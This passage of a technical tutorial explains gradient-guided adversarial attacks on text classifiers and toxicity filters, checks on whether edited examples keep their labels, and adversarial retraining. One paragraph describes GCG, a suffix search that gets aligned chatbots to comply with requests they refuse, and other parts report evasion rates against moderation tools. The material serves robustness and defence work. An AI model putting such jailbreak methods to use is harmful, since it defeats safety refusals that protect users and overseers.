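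The amount of computation depends on the number of versions the search keeps, $b$ (which no longer stands for a letter), and the number of edits allowed, $r$. It also depends on the text length $L$ and the alphabet size $|V|$ if the search calculates the loss for every possible flip. This table compares the computation required for $b = 10$, $r = 5$, $L = 200$ and $|V| = 70$.

| Search | Order of the cost | Passes through the classifier |
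|---|---|---|
| HotFlip with beam search | $br$ | 50 forward and 50 backward |
| Beam search with exact losses | $brL\lvert V\rvert$ | 700,000 forward |
| Every combination of five flips | $\binom{L}{r}\lvert V\rvert^r$ | about 4 × 10^18 forward |

At a thousand passes a second, HotFlip would take a tenth of a second per text, while the same beam search with exact losses would take nearly 12 minutes. An attacker might be willing to wait that long for one text, but this is far too slow for adversarial training, which needs new examples throughout.

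### What the estimate ignores

The slopes describe what happens when a one-hot vector changes very slightly. A flip is a larger change, so the estimate is wrong if the loss levels off or reverses direction along the way. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that language models handle badly, likewise notes that the approximation for token swaps works best when the new token's vector is close to the old one. The estimate for an insertion also ignores how its flips affect each other.

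Ebrahimi and colleagues report in a conference poster that the gradient method is much faster but needs one more flip on average to fool the classifier, apparently because of these errors.

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, got a similar result on abusive comments. They trained a character-level classifier on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions and counted the flips needed to change its answer on toxic ones. They also built HotFlip+, a more careful version of HotFlip that uses the gradient to narrow down the flips and then runs the classifier on many of those that remain. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated swearing, so they gave separate averages for the rest.

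| Attack | Flips per comment | Flips without repeated swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 |

HotFlip+ used 1.3 fewer flips than the beam of 10 but took nearly three times as long per comment. Judging by the table, beam search seems worthwhile mainly for comments with many insults to disguise, since greedy search was almost as good for the others.

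Two experiments measured more directly how well the gradient ranks replacements. In the translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed one character in every word of each German test sentence and compared the estimated and actual increases in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean the estimates ordered the sentences perfectly. But they compared totals for whole sentences, while an attacker needs to rank different edits of the same sentence. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, came closer to testing this, using models that retrieve documents for a search engine. The gradient ranked the best replacement token first only 9% of the time, but in the top ten 58% of the time. This supports using the gradient to make a shortlist and then checking it exactly, as HotFlip+ does.

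### Results on news and abusive comments

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorts news items into four categories: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. In this classifier, a convolutional network builds a vector for each word from its characters, and a recurrent network then processes the word vectors in order. They trained the classifier on 120,000 items. The attack used a beam size of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters in an item.

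An attack counted as a success only if the classifier chose the wrong category with at least a set confidence. Even at a required confidence of 0.9, HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the items. At 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. It chose flips about 80% of the time and made two deletions for every insertion. A black-box attack that tried random character changes did much worse, as did greedy search when the required confidence was high.

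The classifier correctly labeled an item about South Africa's Soweto township marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism" as World, with 57% confidence. When HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the label changed to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence. This item was easy to attack because the classifier's initial confidence was low. At the average rate, an attack on its 98 characters would have changed about four of them instead of one. In another case, though, the classifier started with 75% confidence in World, and changing "opposition" to "oBposition" was enough to switch the label to Business, with 94% confidence. Human readers' median accuracy was less than two percentage points lower on the edited items than on the originals.

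An attacker needs a filter's gradients to run HotFlip on it. To avoid this requirement, Gil and colleagues ran HotFlip on their own toxicity classifier and trained a second network to imitate the attack. Given a comment, this network predicts which character to change and what to change it to, without needing gradients from any classifier. It also produced examples 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with beam search.

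Gil and colleagues then attacked 136 toxic comments until their own classifier labeled them non-toxic, and sent the results to Google's Perspective API, which Hosseini and colleagues had fooled by hand two years earlier. The average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67 after about five flips per comment. The edits made for one model also worked on the other for 42% of the comments, which no longer scored above 0.7, the range Gil and colleagues treated as toxic. In one comment, a version of the attack changed "die" to "dke", and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.32.

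### Why one letter moves a word so far

A model with a whole-word vocabulary gives all unknown words the same vector. The character-level news classifier calculates a vector for any string, including strings it has never seen. The filters in its convolutional network span six characters each, so in a word as short as "mood", any filter that covers the whole word also covers the changed letter. The resulting vector can land near words that happen to look similar but have nothing to do with the original. Ebrahimi and colleagues list the nearest neighbours of several edited words:

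| Edit | Nearest words after the edit |
|---|---|
| "past" to "pas!t" | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| "Alps" to "llps" | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| "talk" to "taln" | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| "local" to "loral" | moral, Moral, coral, morals |

A reader would easily guess "local" from "loral", but the later layers of the network receive a vector close to that of "moral". Ebrahimi and colleagues chose examples in which the original word was no longer among the edited word's five nearest neighbours, so they show how far a vector can move but not how often this happens. They argued that character-level models are easier to fool because their vectors lie closer together than those of a word-level model, which leaves less room for error.

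### Models that read subword tokens

BERT and most later language models read subword tokens, so HotFlip's character attack doesn't work on them without changes. Their one-hot vectors have an entry for each token, so there is no gradient for an individual character. A character edit can also change the number of tokens, which shifts the rest of the input. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", a single token. Changing one letter to make "bosfon" splits it into three tokens, "bo", "sf" and "on". HotFlip would have to predict the effect of replacing one vector with three.

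This splitting makes subword models sensitive to typing errors. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that across five families of tokenisers, changing one character altered the token sequence by 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered it by only 1.0 to 1.7. They also trained one character-level model and three subword models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of the characters replaced at random, the character-level model kept 70% of its performance on clean text, and the subword models kept between 49% and 55%. However, for the same number of altered tokens, editing words disturbed the models' representations about three times as much as editing characters, so the number of altered tokens doesn't fully explain the effect of an edit.

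*TokSuite* (2025), which compares tokenisers, reports that those that keep whole words as single tokens tend to handle typos worse than those that use smaller pieces.

Tao and colleagues used random errors, while Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the most damaging ones. Tao and colleagues' results therefore don't necessarily contradict the view that character-level models are especially fragile. A character-level model may cope well with ordinary typos and still be easy to attack for someone who has the gradient for every letter.

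Liu and colleagues worked around the missing gradients by swapping subword tokens instead of characters. Their attack uses the gradient to find the most important words and splits each one into a beginning, a middle and an end. It then replaces the middle with a weighted mixture of all possible tokens. The weights, unlike a choice between tokens, can change gradually, so the attack can adjust them by following the gradient. Penalties favour tokens that have the same length and look similar. Finally, the attack picks a real token from the mixture, which can turn "dallas" into "da11as".

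*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more effective black-box attack called Charmer. It tests every position in the text, including the gaps between characters, by putting a space there and checking the loss. It then tries every character at the most sensitive positions, keeps the most damaging edit and repeats the process. Against a BERT classifier for the same kind of news items used to test HotFlip, Charmer succeeded 98.51% of the time with an average of 3.68 edits. Liu and colleagues' method succeeded 86.72% of the time with an average of 15.71 edits, and took about 20 times as long. Charmer needs many queries for a long text because the first step alone takes about two per character.

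### Flipping whole words

The same formula works for words if the one-hot vectors have an entry for each word in the vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a convolutional network that sorts sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. Left to itself, the attack would often change the meaning, so they restricted it:

- The embeddings of the old and new words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
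- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
- The attack could not replace stop words, or swap a word for another form of itself.

Under these rules, HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, or 2% of the sentences the classifier had labeled correctly. In one, a reviewer calls "Enigma" a "good" name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's prediction, although the review remained just as negative.

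Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples posed less of a threat to word-level models. Later synonym attacks suggest that this was too optimistic. TextFooler, with a looser similarity limit and no cap on the number of swaps, fooled BERT, a stronger classifier, on most reviews. So the 2% probably reflects the strict rules and the limit of two flips more than any robustness in the classifier. HotFlip is also less useful here because, after filtering, a word may have only a handful of permitted replacements, few enough for the attack to check each one exactly.

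### From HotFlip to greedy coordinate gradient

HotFlip's estimate has proved more useful for attacks that don't need to preserve the meaning of each word. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used it to find a short string of words that fools a classifier when placed in front of any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts and estimated the effect of each replacement from the embeddings:

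$$(\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e})^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}} J$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the embedding of the current word and $\mathbf{e}'$ is the embedding of its replacement. The estimate is the same quantity as HotFlip's difference of two slopes. The search took the replacements with the best estimates and compared their actual losses. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The attack works much like the lists of good words that Lowd and Meek used against spam filters, except that it had to avoid words with an obvious sentiment.

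*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the method to help a model instead of attacking it, searching for words that, when added to a review, get a language model to classify the review correctly without further training. AutoPrompt changes one position at a time. It shortlists the tokens with the best estimates (10 or 100 in the paper's sentiment tests), runs the model with each and keeps the one that performs best.

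Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, applies this kind of search to chatbots. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed it to find a suffix that makes a chatbot comply with a request it would normally refuse. The loss is low when the chatbot is likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase that agrees to the request. GCG repeats these steps:

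1. Calculate the slope of the loss for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative slopes, which should lower the loss most.
3. Draw a batch of single-token swaps at random from all the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each swap in the batch and keep the one with the lowest loss.

HotFlip searches for the largest increase in loss to make the classifier get the answer wrong, whereas GCG searches for the largest decrease to produce one particular answer. GCG also leaves out the slope of the current token, since it is the same for all candidates at a given position and subtracting it wouldn't change their order.

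GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in that it considers all positions at once instead of choosing one in advance, and this change had a large effect. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna, an open chatbot, produce 100 specific harmful strings, GCG succeeded with 88% of them and AutoPrompt with 25%. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested GCG on models with between 0.5 and 20 billion parameters and found that it had less success on the larger ones.

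An attacker willing to replace whole tokens can also avoid the problem that subword models pose for HotFlip. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens for each chosen position, then checked them exactly. These swaps disrupted predictions more than random tokens in the same positions in all six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models they tested. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) group HotFlip and GCG together as gradient-guided attacks. They use HotFlip's token swaps to attack and train models that rank search results or score chatbots' replies.

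## Checking that the edited text still deserves its label

An attack program can check whether an edit changed the classifier's answer, but not whether it changed the correct answer. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attack changed "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" to "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" The toxicity classifier correctly labeled the new version harmless, but the program counted the edit as a successful attack.

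An invalid example like this inflates the attack success rate, which makes the classifier look more vulnerable than it is. If the developer then retrains on the example with its old label, "toxic", the classifier also learns to flag compliments.

The search also tends to favour invalid examples. Suppose a classifier gives "abusive" a probability of 0.60 for a disguised insult and 0.02 for a compliment. Under the old label the losses are 0.51 and 3.91, so a search for the edit with the highest loss would select the compliment. This will happen more often as the classifier gets better at recognising real changes of meaning.

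### What readers made of the edits

In the HotFlip study, character edits only slightly reduced people's accuracy in labelling news items. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 items, 150 from each category, that their classifier had labelled correctly. They edited half of them until the classifier got them wrong, and at least three crowd workers then labelled each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the edited items. This is a fairly easy test, because a reader who can't make out one word can still tell the topic from the others, whereas an insult may depend on a single word.

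Synonym swaps did much worse. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler's attacks on BERT and the genetic algorithm's attacks on a recurrent network. They asked readers to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and set 4 ("agree") as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Earlier studies had often asked whether the two texts were "similar", and readers may well say yes if only a few words differ. An automatic grammar checker also found new errors in 38% of the edited texts.

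PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, often picks the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in news items. They found that 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% used one for a different sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". A program decided which sense was right, and such programs make mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

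Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints until readers agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 between swapped words and to 0.98 between sentences, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. The attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDb reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. Removing only that limit raised the success rate on Yelp to 74.6%, while removing only the grammar check raised it to 5.8%.

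Those low figures probably understate the danger, because such strict limits also exclude swaps that readers would accept. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, although they judged the attacks even more harshly. They collected 100 swaps without context from each of four attacks on BERT, and another 100 from each with a few words of context. Workers rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that each swap preserved the meaning. In context, only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

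Most attacks swap several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of attacks in which every swap was acceptable:

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words, and $q$ is the share of swaps that readers accepted. With $q$ at 0.24, an attack that changes two words has about a 6% chance of being valid, and one that changes four has a 0.3% chance. The estimated share of valid attacks was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so the paper's headline finding is that between 96% and 99% of attacks do not preserve meaning. This estimate is based on readers' judgments of single swaps, not full texts, and it assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this assumption makes the estimated share of valid attacks too high, because a reader who sees several odd words is less likely to accept any of them.

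A text can lose some of its meaning and still deserve its label, however. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative, mixing edited reviews with unedited ones. The readers gave 71.86% of the edited reviews their original label, compared with 88.78% of the unedited ones. Both studies covered these four attacks:

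| Attack | Edited reviews that readers gave the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Single swaps in context that readers accepted (Hauser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 24% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 7% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 3% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, with the two that use masked language models at the bottom, but their results for TextFooler differ widely. Most of its swaps changed the meaning somewhat in one study, while readers in the other labelled its reviews almost as reliably as unedited ones. Adversarial training depends on the label staying correct, so TextFooler's examples are much more usable than the 96% figure suggests. BAE's are not, because readers matched the original label at a rate close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

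Morris and colleagues also trained BERT on each kind of example. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 film-review sentences, and the stricter attack produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on clean text, and adding the stricter ones slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. The sets differed so much in size that the experiment can't separate the effects of quality and quantity.

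### When clumsy text is good enough

Bad grammar and odd word choices don't necessarily stop an attack from working. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses real security situations to question the common assumption that a change is more dangerous if it is harder to notice. Morris and colleagues, despite their strict constraints, mention one such situation, in which someone who shares a pirated PDF may alter it to get past a filter, and the people who download it know this and don't mind.

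Spam and abuse are often like this too. A spammer needs readers to understand the offer, and an abuser needs the victim to understand the insult. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an attack changed "Sword is an imbecile!" to "Sword is an knucklehead!", which is ungrammatical but still insulting. Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that some malicious text, such as phishing emails and fake news, does have to look genuine. They show a fake news story that few readers would believe after an attack introduced a "Donald Hobo".

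How natural a text must be therefore depends on the filter, and this can greatly change the measured risk. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, trained a detector to recognise edited text and allowed attacks to use only edits that it missed. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on short film reviews fell from 80.5% to 35.2%, and a character attack's from 82.2% to 8.5%. The lower figures are appropriate when the filter's operator also blocks text that looks edited. Such blocking would be hard to justify on an ordinary comment site, where people often misspell words.

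Unnatural text may still be useful for training. BERT's accuracy on clean text was 87.1% when Wang and colleagues added reviews with random synonym swaps to its training set, and 88.3% when they chose swaps that the detector flagged as unnatural. The test set had only about 1,000 reviews, so the gain is roughly a dozen more reviews classified correctly.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, tested whether edited hate speech was still hateful. They took 120 hateful texts written by language models and ran five attacks against three detectors: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and an open classifier called TweetHate. Three of the researchers then read 450 of the edited texts and passed those that were still hateful and still targeted the same group. For the character and synonym attacks, between 71.4% and 100% passed, depending on the attack and the detector. Only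 34.8% to 44.4% passed when a language model had paraphrased the whole text.

Most of the failures occurred because an attack had replaced the word for the targeted group. Shen and colleagues therefore ran TextFooler again and barred it from changing those words:

| Detector | Attack success rate | Still hateful | Attack success rate, group words protected | Still hateful, group words protected |
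|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 96.6% | 73.3% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 97.4% | 92.6% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| TweetHate | 97.5% | 85.7% | 95.2% | 100% |

The restricted attack succeeded less often but was more dangerous. For Perspective, multiplying the success rate by the percentage of texts still hateful shows that about 81% of texts both got through and stayed hateful with the restriction, compared with about 71% without it. Each percentage for hatefulness comes from 30 texts at most, so a difference of a few points means little. Even so, this is strong evidence that these detectors' vulnerability is not just a result of invalid examples. It also suggests that one rule suited to the task can preserve the label while lowering the attack's success rate much less than strict general limits on similarity do.

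### Filtering 940,000 toxic examples

Zhu and colleagues built TaeBench to provide a large set of checked adversarial examples for toxicity classifiers. They started with toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and offensive tweets, and attacked three classifiers of their own with 25 attack recipes. Twenty were variants of an attack called ToxicTrap, and the others included TextFooler, PWWS and A2T. An attack succeeded only if the classifier called a toxic text harmless. This produced 936,742 examples, which then went through four filters:

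1. Remove exact duplicates.
2. Remove texts with poor grammar, using the same grammar checker as Morris and colleagues.
3. Remove unnatural texts, using a classifier trained on about 2,400 human judgements. "Natural" included internet slang and anything else a person might plausibly write.
4. Keep a text only if two models both call it toxic. One was Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, which saw five worked examples and was right 76% of the time. The other was a toxicity classifier trained further on human labels of edited texts.

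To measure the effect, three annotators judged the toxicity of 200 random examples from each stage, and three judged their naturalness. A fourth person settled any disagreement.

| Stage | Examples left | Toxic according to readers | Natural according to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar checked | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
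| Unnatural text removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Label checked | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Filtering for grammar and naturalness hardly changed the share of texts that were toxic, so neither was a good guide to the label. The last filter, a toxicity classifier, changed the share more, but by the readers' estimates it removed about 104,000 texts that were still toxic along with about 33,000 that no longer were. These numbers are rough because the readers checked only 200 texts at each stage, but most of the discarded texts were probably valid. Because the examples are meant to fool toxicity classifiers, this filter will also tend to discard the best-disguised insults, which a developer would most like to keep.

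The filtered examples still fooled other systems. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 77.2% of the Wikipedia test examples, OpenAI's moderation service missed 21.7%, and NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed 8.9%. NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest, but it also flagged 60.3% of the harmless comments that Zhu and colleagues had edited to look toxic.

Zhu and colleagues then retrained DistilBERT and an open toxicity classifier called detoxify. To isolate the effect of filtering, they compared the filtered examples with an equally large random sample of unfiltered ones.

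| Added to the training set | DistilBERT: toxic examples missed | DistilBERT: edited harmless texts flagged | detoxify: toxic examples missed | detoxify: edited harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Unfiltered examples | 16.6% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Filtered examples | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Filtered examples and a balancing share of edited harmless texts | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

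Retraining greatly reduced the number of misses, but filtering helped DistilBERT by only two points and detoxify not at all. That isn't very surprising, because about 88% of the raw examples were already valid. Filtering might have helped more on a set made with BAE, whose edits often change the label. The test examples were also saved examples from the same 25 recipes, so we can't tell from these results how either classifier would do against a fresh attack.

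Retraining also made both classifiers flag many more edited harmless texts. Every edited text in the new training data was toxic, so the classifiers probably learned to treat signs of editing as signs of toxicity. Adding harmless edited texts, repeated often enough to balance the toxic ones, removed most or all of the increase. The detoxify figures probably come from a very small test, since they fit a set of 126 texts but not the 1,575 edited harmless Wikipedia comments.

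### Edits the classifier should notice

A classifier can also be too stable. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls ordinary adversarial examples "fickle", because the classifier changes its prediction when the correct label hasn't changed. In an "obstinate" example, a small edit changes the correct label but the classifier's prediction stays the same. A filter might, for instance, still flag "you're an idiot" after someone changes "idiot" to "genius".

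Training against synonym swaps could make this error more common. The network learns to give nearly the same prediction for texts that are close together in its internal representation, where "good" may be closer to "bad" than to some of its own synonyms.

Chen and colleagues tested this on two sentence-pair tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and recognising duplicate questions. They trained the models with SAFER, which randomly swaps words for near neighbours without checking whether the swap fools the model. They then attacked the models with synonyms and, separately, with a single antonym. On the first task, SAFER cut the synonym attack's success rate against BERT from 36.6% to 10.6%, but the antonym attack's success rate rose from 57.5% to 63.3%. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the synonym attack's success rate fell from 30.9% to 10.0%, while the antonym attack's rose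 from 55.9% to 67.2%.

The evidence is weaker for adversarial training proper. When Chen and colleagues trained with A2T, which does search for swaps that fool the model, the antonym attack's success on the first task changed by about one point, down for BERT and up for RoBERTa. On duplicate questions, it fell from 44.9% to 36.3% for BERT and rose by two points for RoBERTa. Invalid training examples may explain part of SAFER's result. Chen and colleagues took their synonyms from GloVe, a set of ordinary word embeddings, so the synonyms may have included some antonyms, and training on those would have directly taught the models to ignore antonym swaps.

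Their remedy is to train on both kinds of edit. One version adds this term to the loss:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(x, x_{\text{syn}}) + m - d(x, x_{\text{ant}})\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two texts in the network's internal representation, $x_{\text{syn}}$ is the text with synonyms swapped in, $x_{\text{ant}}$ is the text with an antonym swapped in, and $m$ is a margin. The term is zero only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least $m$. This training reduced the antonym attack's success rate against BERT on the first task from 57.5% to 34.3%, and the synonym attack's from 36.6% to 25.7%. It protected against synonyms much less than SAFER did.

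These numbers may not apply to abuse filters. Chen and colleagues also tested toxic comments, but comments with added toxic words already got past the classifier almost every time, so there was no trade-off to measure.

### A checking procedure

A developer can combine the better parts of these studies:

1. **Decide what determines the label.** For hate speech, protect the words that name a group. For reviews, exclude antonyms. For character edits, reject any flip that produces a real word, as HotFlip does.
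2. **Apply the constraints during the search.** An attack stops at its first success, so if that example is invalid and the developer discards it later, a valid one may go unfound. Compare each version with the original text, and not with the previous version. When Hauser and colleagues made that one change to TextFooler, its success on news items fell from 85% to 25%.
3. **Draw a random sample from each attack separately.** Readers' agreement with the original label ranged from 55% to 88% across the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues studied, and an overall average would hide this. If 90% of a sample of 200 is valid, the margin of error is about four points either way.
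4. **Have at least three people label each text.** Mix in unedited texts, and don't show the readers the original version or the classifier's answer. The unedited texts provide a baseline, since readers disagree with some of the original labels as well. Include a few questions with obvious answers. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fitted the sentence.
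5. **Measure agreement between the readers.** The percentage of matching answers can mislead. If two people each call 90% of texts hateful at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Shen and colleagues' readers reached 0.788. If alpha is low, the definition of the label probably needs work before anyone retrains a classifier on it.

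6. **Correct the labels where readers agree that they changed.** A former insult that is now a compliment can go into the training set as "harmless", where it teaches the classifier to notice the difference. Leave out texts on which the readers remain divided.

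## Retraining on the generated examples

Once the edited texts have labels that readers would agree with, the developer can train the classifier on them. The most important decisions are how much weight to give the edited texts relative to clean text and how often to generate new ones.

### The combined loss

Mądry and colleagues' formula trains only on the worst version of each text. Developers of text classifiers usually keep the clean version as well, so that the classifier doesn't get worse at the ordinary messages that make up most of its work. Yoo and Qi minimise the average of this sum:

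$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial example made from $x$, and both terms use the same correct label $y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the adversarial example counts. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 makes the two versions count equally. Yoo and Qi used 1 and didn't tune it. In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) weight the clean loss by $\alpha$ and the adversarial loss by $1 - \alpha$, and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. This is the same balance as Yoo and Qi's, since halving the whole sum doesn't change which classifier minimises it.

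A clean text and its edited version can influence training unequally even when they have equal weights. The classifier gave the abusive comment from the first section a 0.95 probability of being abusive, which fell to 0.30 after the worst edit. With the usual loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the classifier's raw score is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. This is 0.05 for the clean comment and 0.70 for the edited one, which is 14 times as large. The gap narrows as the classifier learns to recognise the edited version.

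The number of adversarial examples acts as a second weight alongside $\alpha$. If only one clean text in five has an adversarial version, the edited texts count for much less in the total than $\alpha = 1$ suggests. Comparing two training recipes therefore requires both $\alpha$ and the number of adversarial examples.

Wang and colleagues add a third term, $\lambda \lVert F(x) - F(x_{\text{adv}}) \rVert$, where $F$ gives the raw scores for all the categories and $\lambda$ is another weight, also 0.5. The term penalises the network for scoring the original and adversarial versions differently, even if it classifies both correctly. On 200 news items under attack by PWWS, the term raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 77% to 88%. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that works well on images, left accuracy at 33.5%, lower than the 37.5% of a network with no adversarial training,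 so a loss that works on images may be useless on text. The extra term also makes invalid examples more harmful, since it teaches the network to score them like the originals.

### One batch, added once

The simplest schedule has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean text.
2. Attack it on a sample of the training texts.
3. Discard the invalid results and add the rest to the training set with their correct labels.
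4. Train again on the enlarged set.

Zhu and colleagues retrained their toxicity classifiers on one fixed collection of generated examples. Because the attack runs only once, it can be slow and thorough, and people have time to check its output. Several classifiers can train on the same examples. The method also requires little code, since the TextAttack library of Morris and colleagues includes modules for data augmentation and adversarial training.

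Retraining on generated examples has a weakness, because every example targets the old classifier rather than the retrained one. Suppose "imbecile" got past the old filter. The new filter learns that "imbecile" is an insult, but an attacker who searches again finds that "knucklehead" now works. Wang and colleagues argue that good protection needs plenty of examples made against the current classifier, and that earlier synonym attacks were too slow to supply them. Their timings support the claim about speed. PWWS took 28,203 seconds to attack 200 items classified by a recurrent network that sorts news. At that rate, one pass over the 120,000 training items would take 196 days.

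### New examples in every mini-batch

A mini-batch is the small group of texts that the network processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Generating new examples for every mini-batch keeps them as current as possible, but the attack must then be very fast. Ebrahimi and colleagues used mini-batches of 64 news items and simplified HotFlip to make this practical:

1. Run the classifier forward and backward on the clean items to get the slope for every possible flip.
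2. In each item, pick the flips with the highest estimates, enough to change 20% of the characters, and apply them all at once.
3. Add the edited items to the mini-batch with their correct labels and adjust the parameters.
4. Move on to the next mini-batch with the updated classifier.

The beam search used for testing would take up to 200 forward and 200 backward passes to attack a 200-character item with up to 20 edits. The simplified attack used for training needs one of each. Training covered about 108,000 items for at most 25 epochs (an epoch uses every training item once), which comes to as many as 2.7 million adversarial examples. At a thousand passes a second, the simplified attack would add about an hour and a half in total, and the beam search up to 12 days.

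The faster attack produces lower-quality examples. It computes all the slopes on the original item, so it ignores how one flip changes the effect of the next. It also leaves out insertions and deletions, which take longer to generate by a factor of the maximum word length. It makes up for choosing flips less well by making more of them. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose to flip 20% of the characters because that gave the best accuracy on held-out data, but the beam search needed to change only about 4% to fool the original classifier. The readers in their labelling test saw only the beam search's edits, so nobody has shown that the more heavily damaged training items are still readable. The topic of a news story is probably still recognizable, but an abusive comment might no longer read as abusive if several letters of its only insult have been changed.

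Wang and colleagues did something similar for synonyms. Their attack applies HotFlip's estimate to whole words and considers only near neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. One backward pass gives estimates for every synonym of every word, though the attack needs a new pass after each swap. It took 29 seconds on 200 news items, compared with nearly eight hours for PWWS on the same items. Attacking the full training set would take about five hours, so generating a new example for every text becomes practical, at least for a small recurrent network.

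### New examples before each epoch

Yoo and Qi wanted to train BERT and RoBERTa against a more careful synonym attack. Such an attack runs a second neural network to check that sentences keep their meaning, and a graphics card can't easily hold that network, the classifier and everything that training has to store, all at the same time. They therefore separate the two jobs. The A2T recipe is:

1. Train for one epoch on clean text.
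2. Shuffle the training set and attack texts from the top of the list, skipping any on which the attack fails, until there are adversarial examples equal to 20% of the set.
3. Train for one epoch on all the clean texts plus these examples.
4. Throw the examples away and return to step 2, for three adversarial epochs in total.

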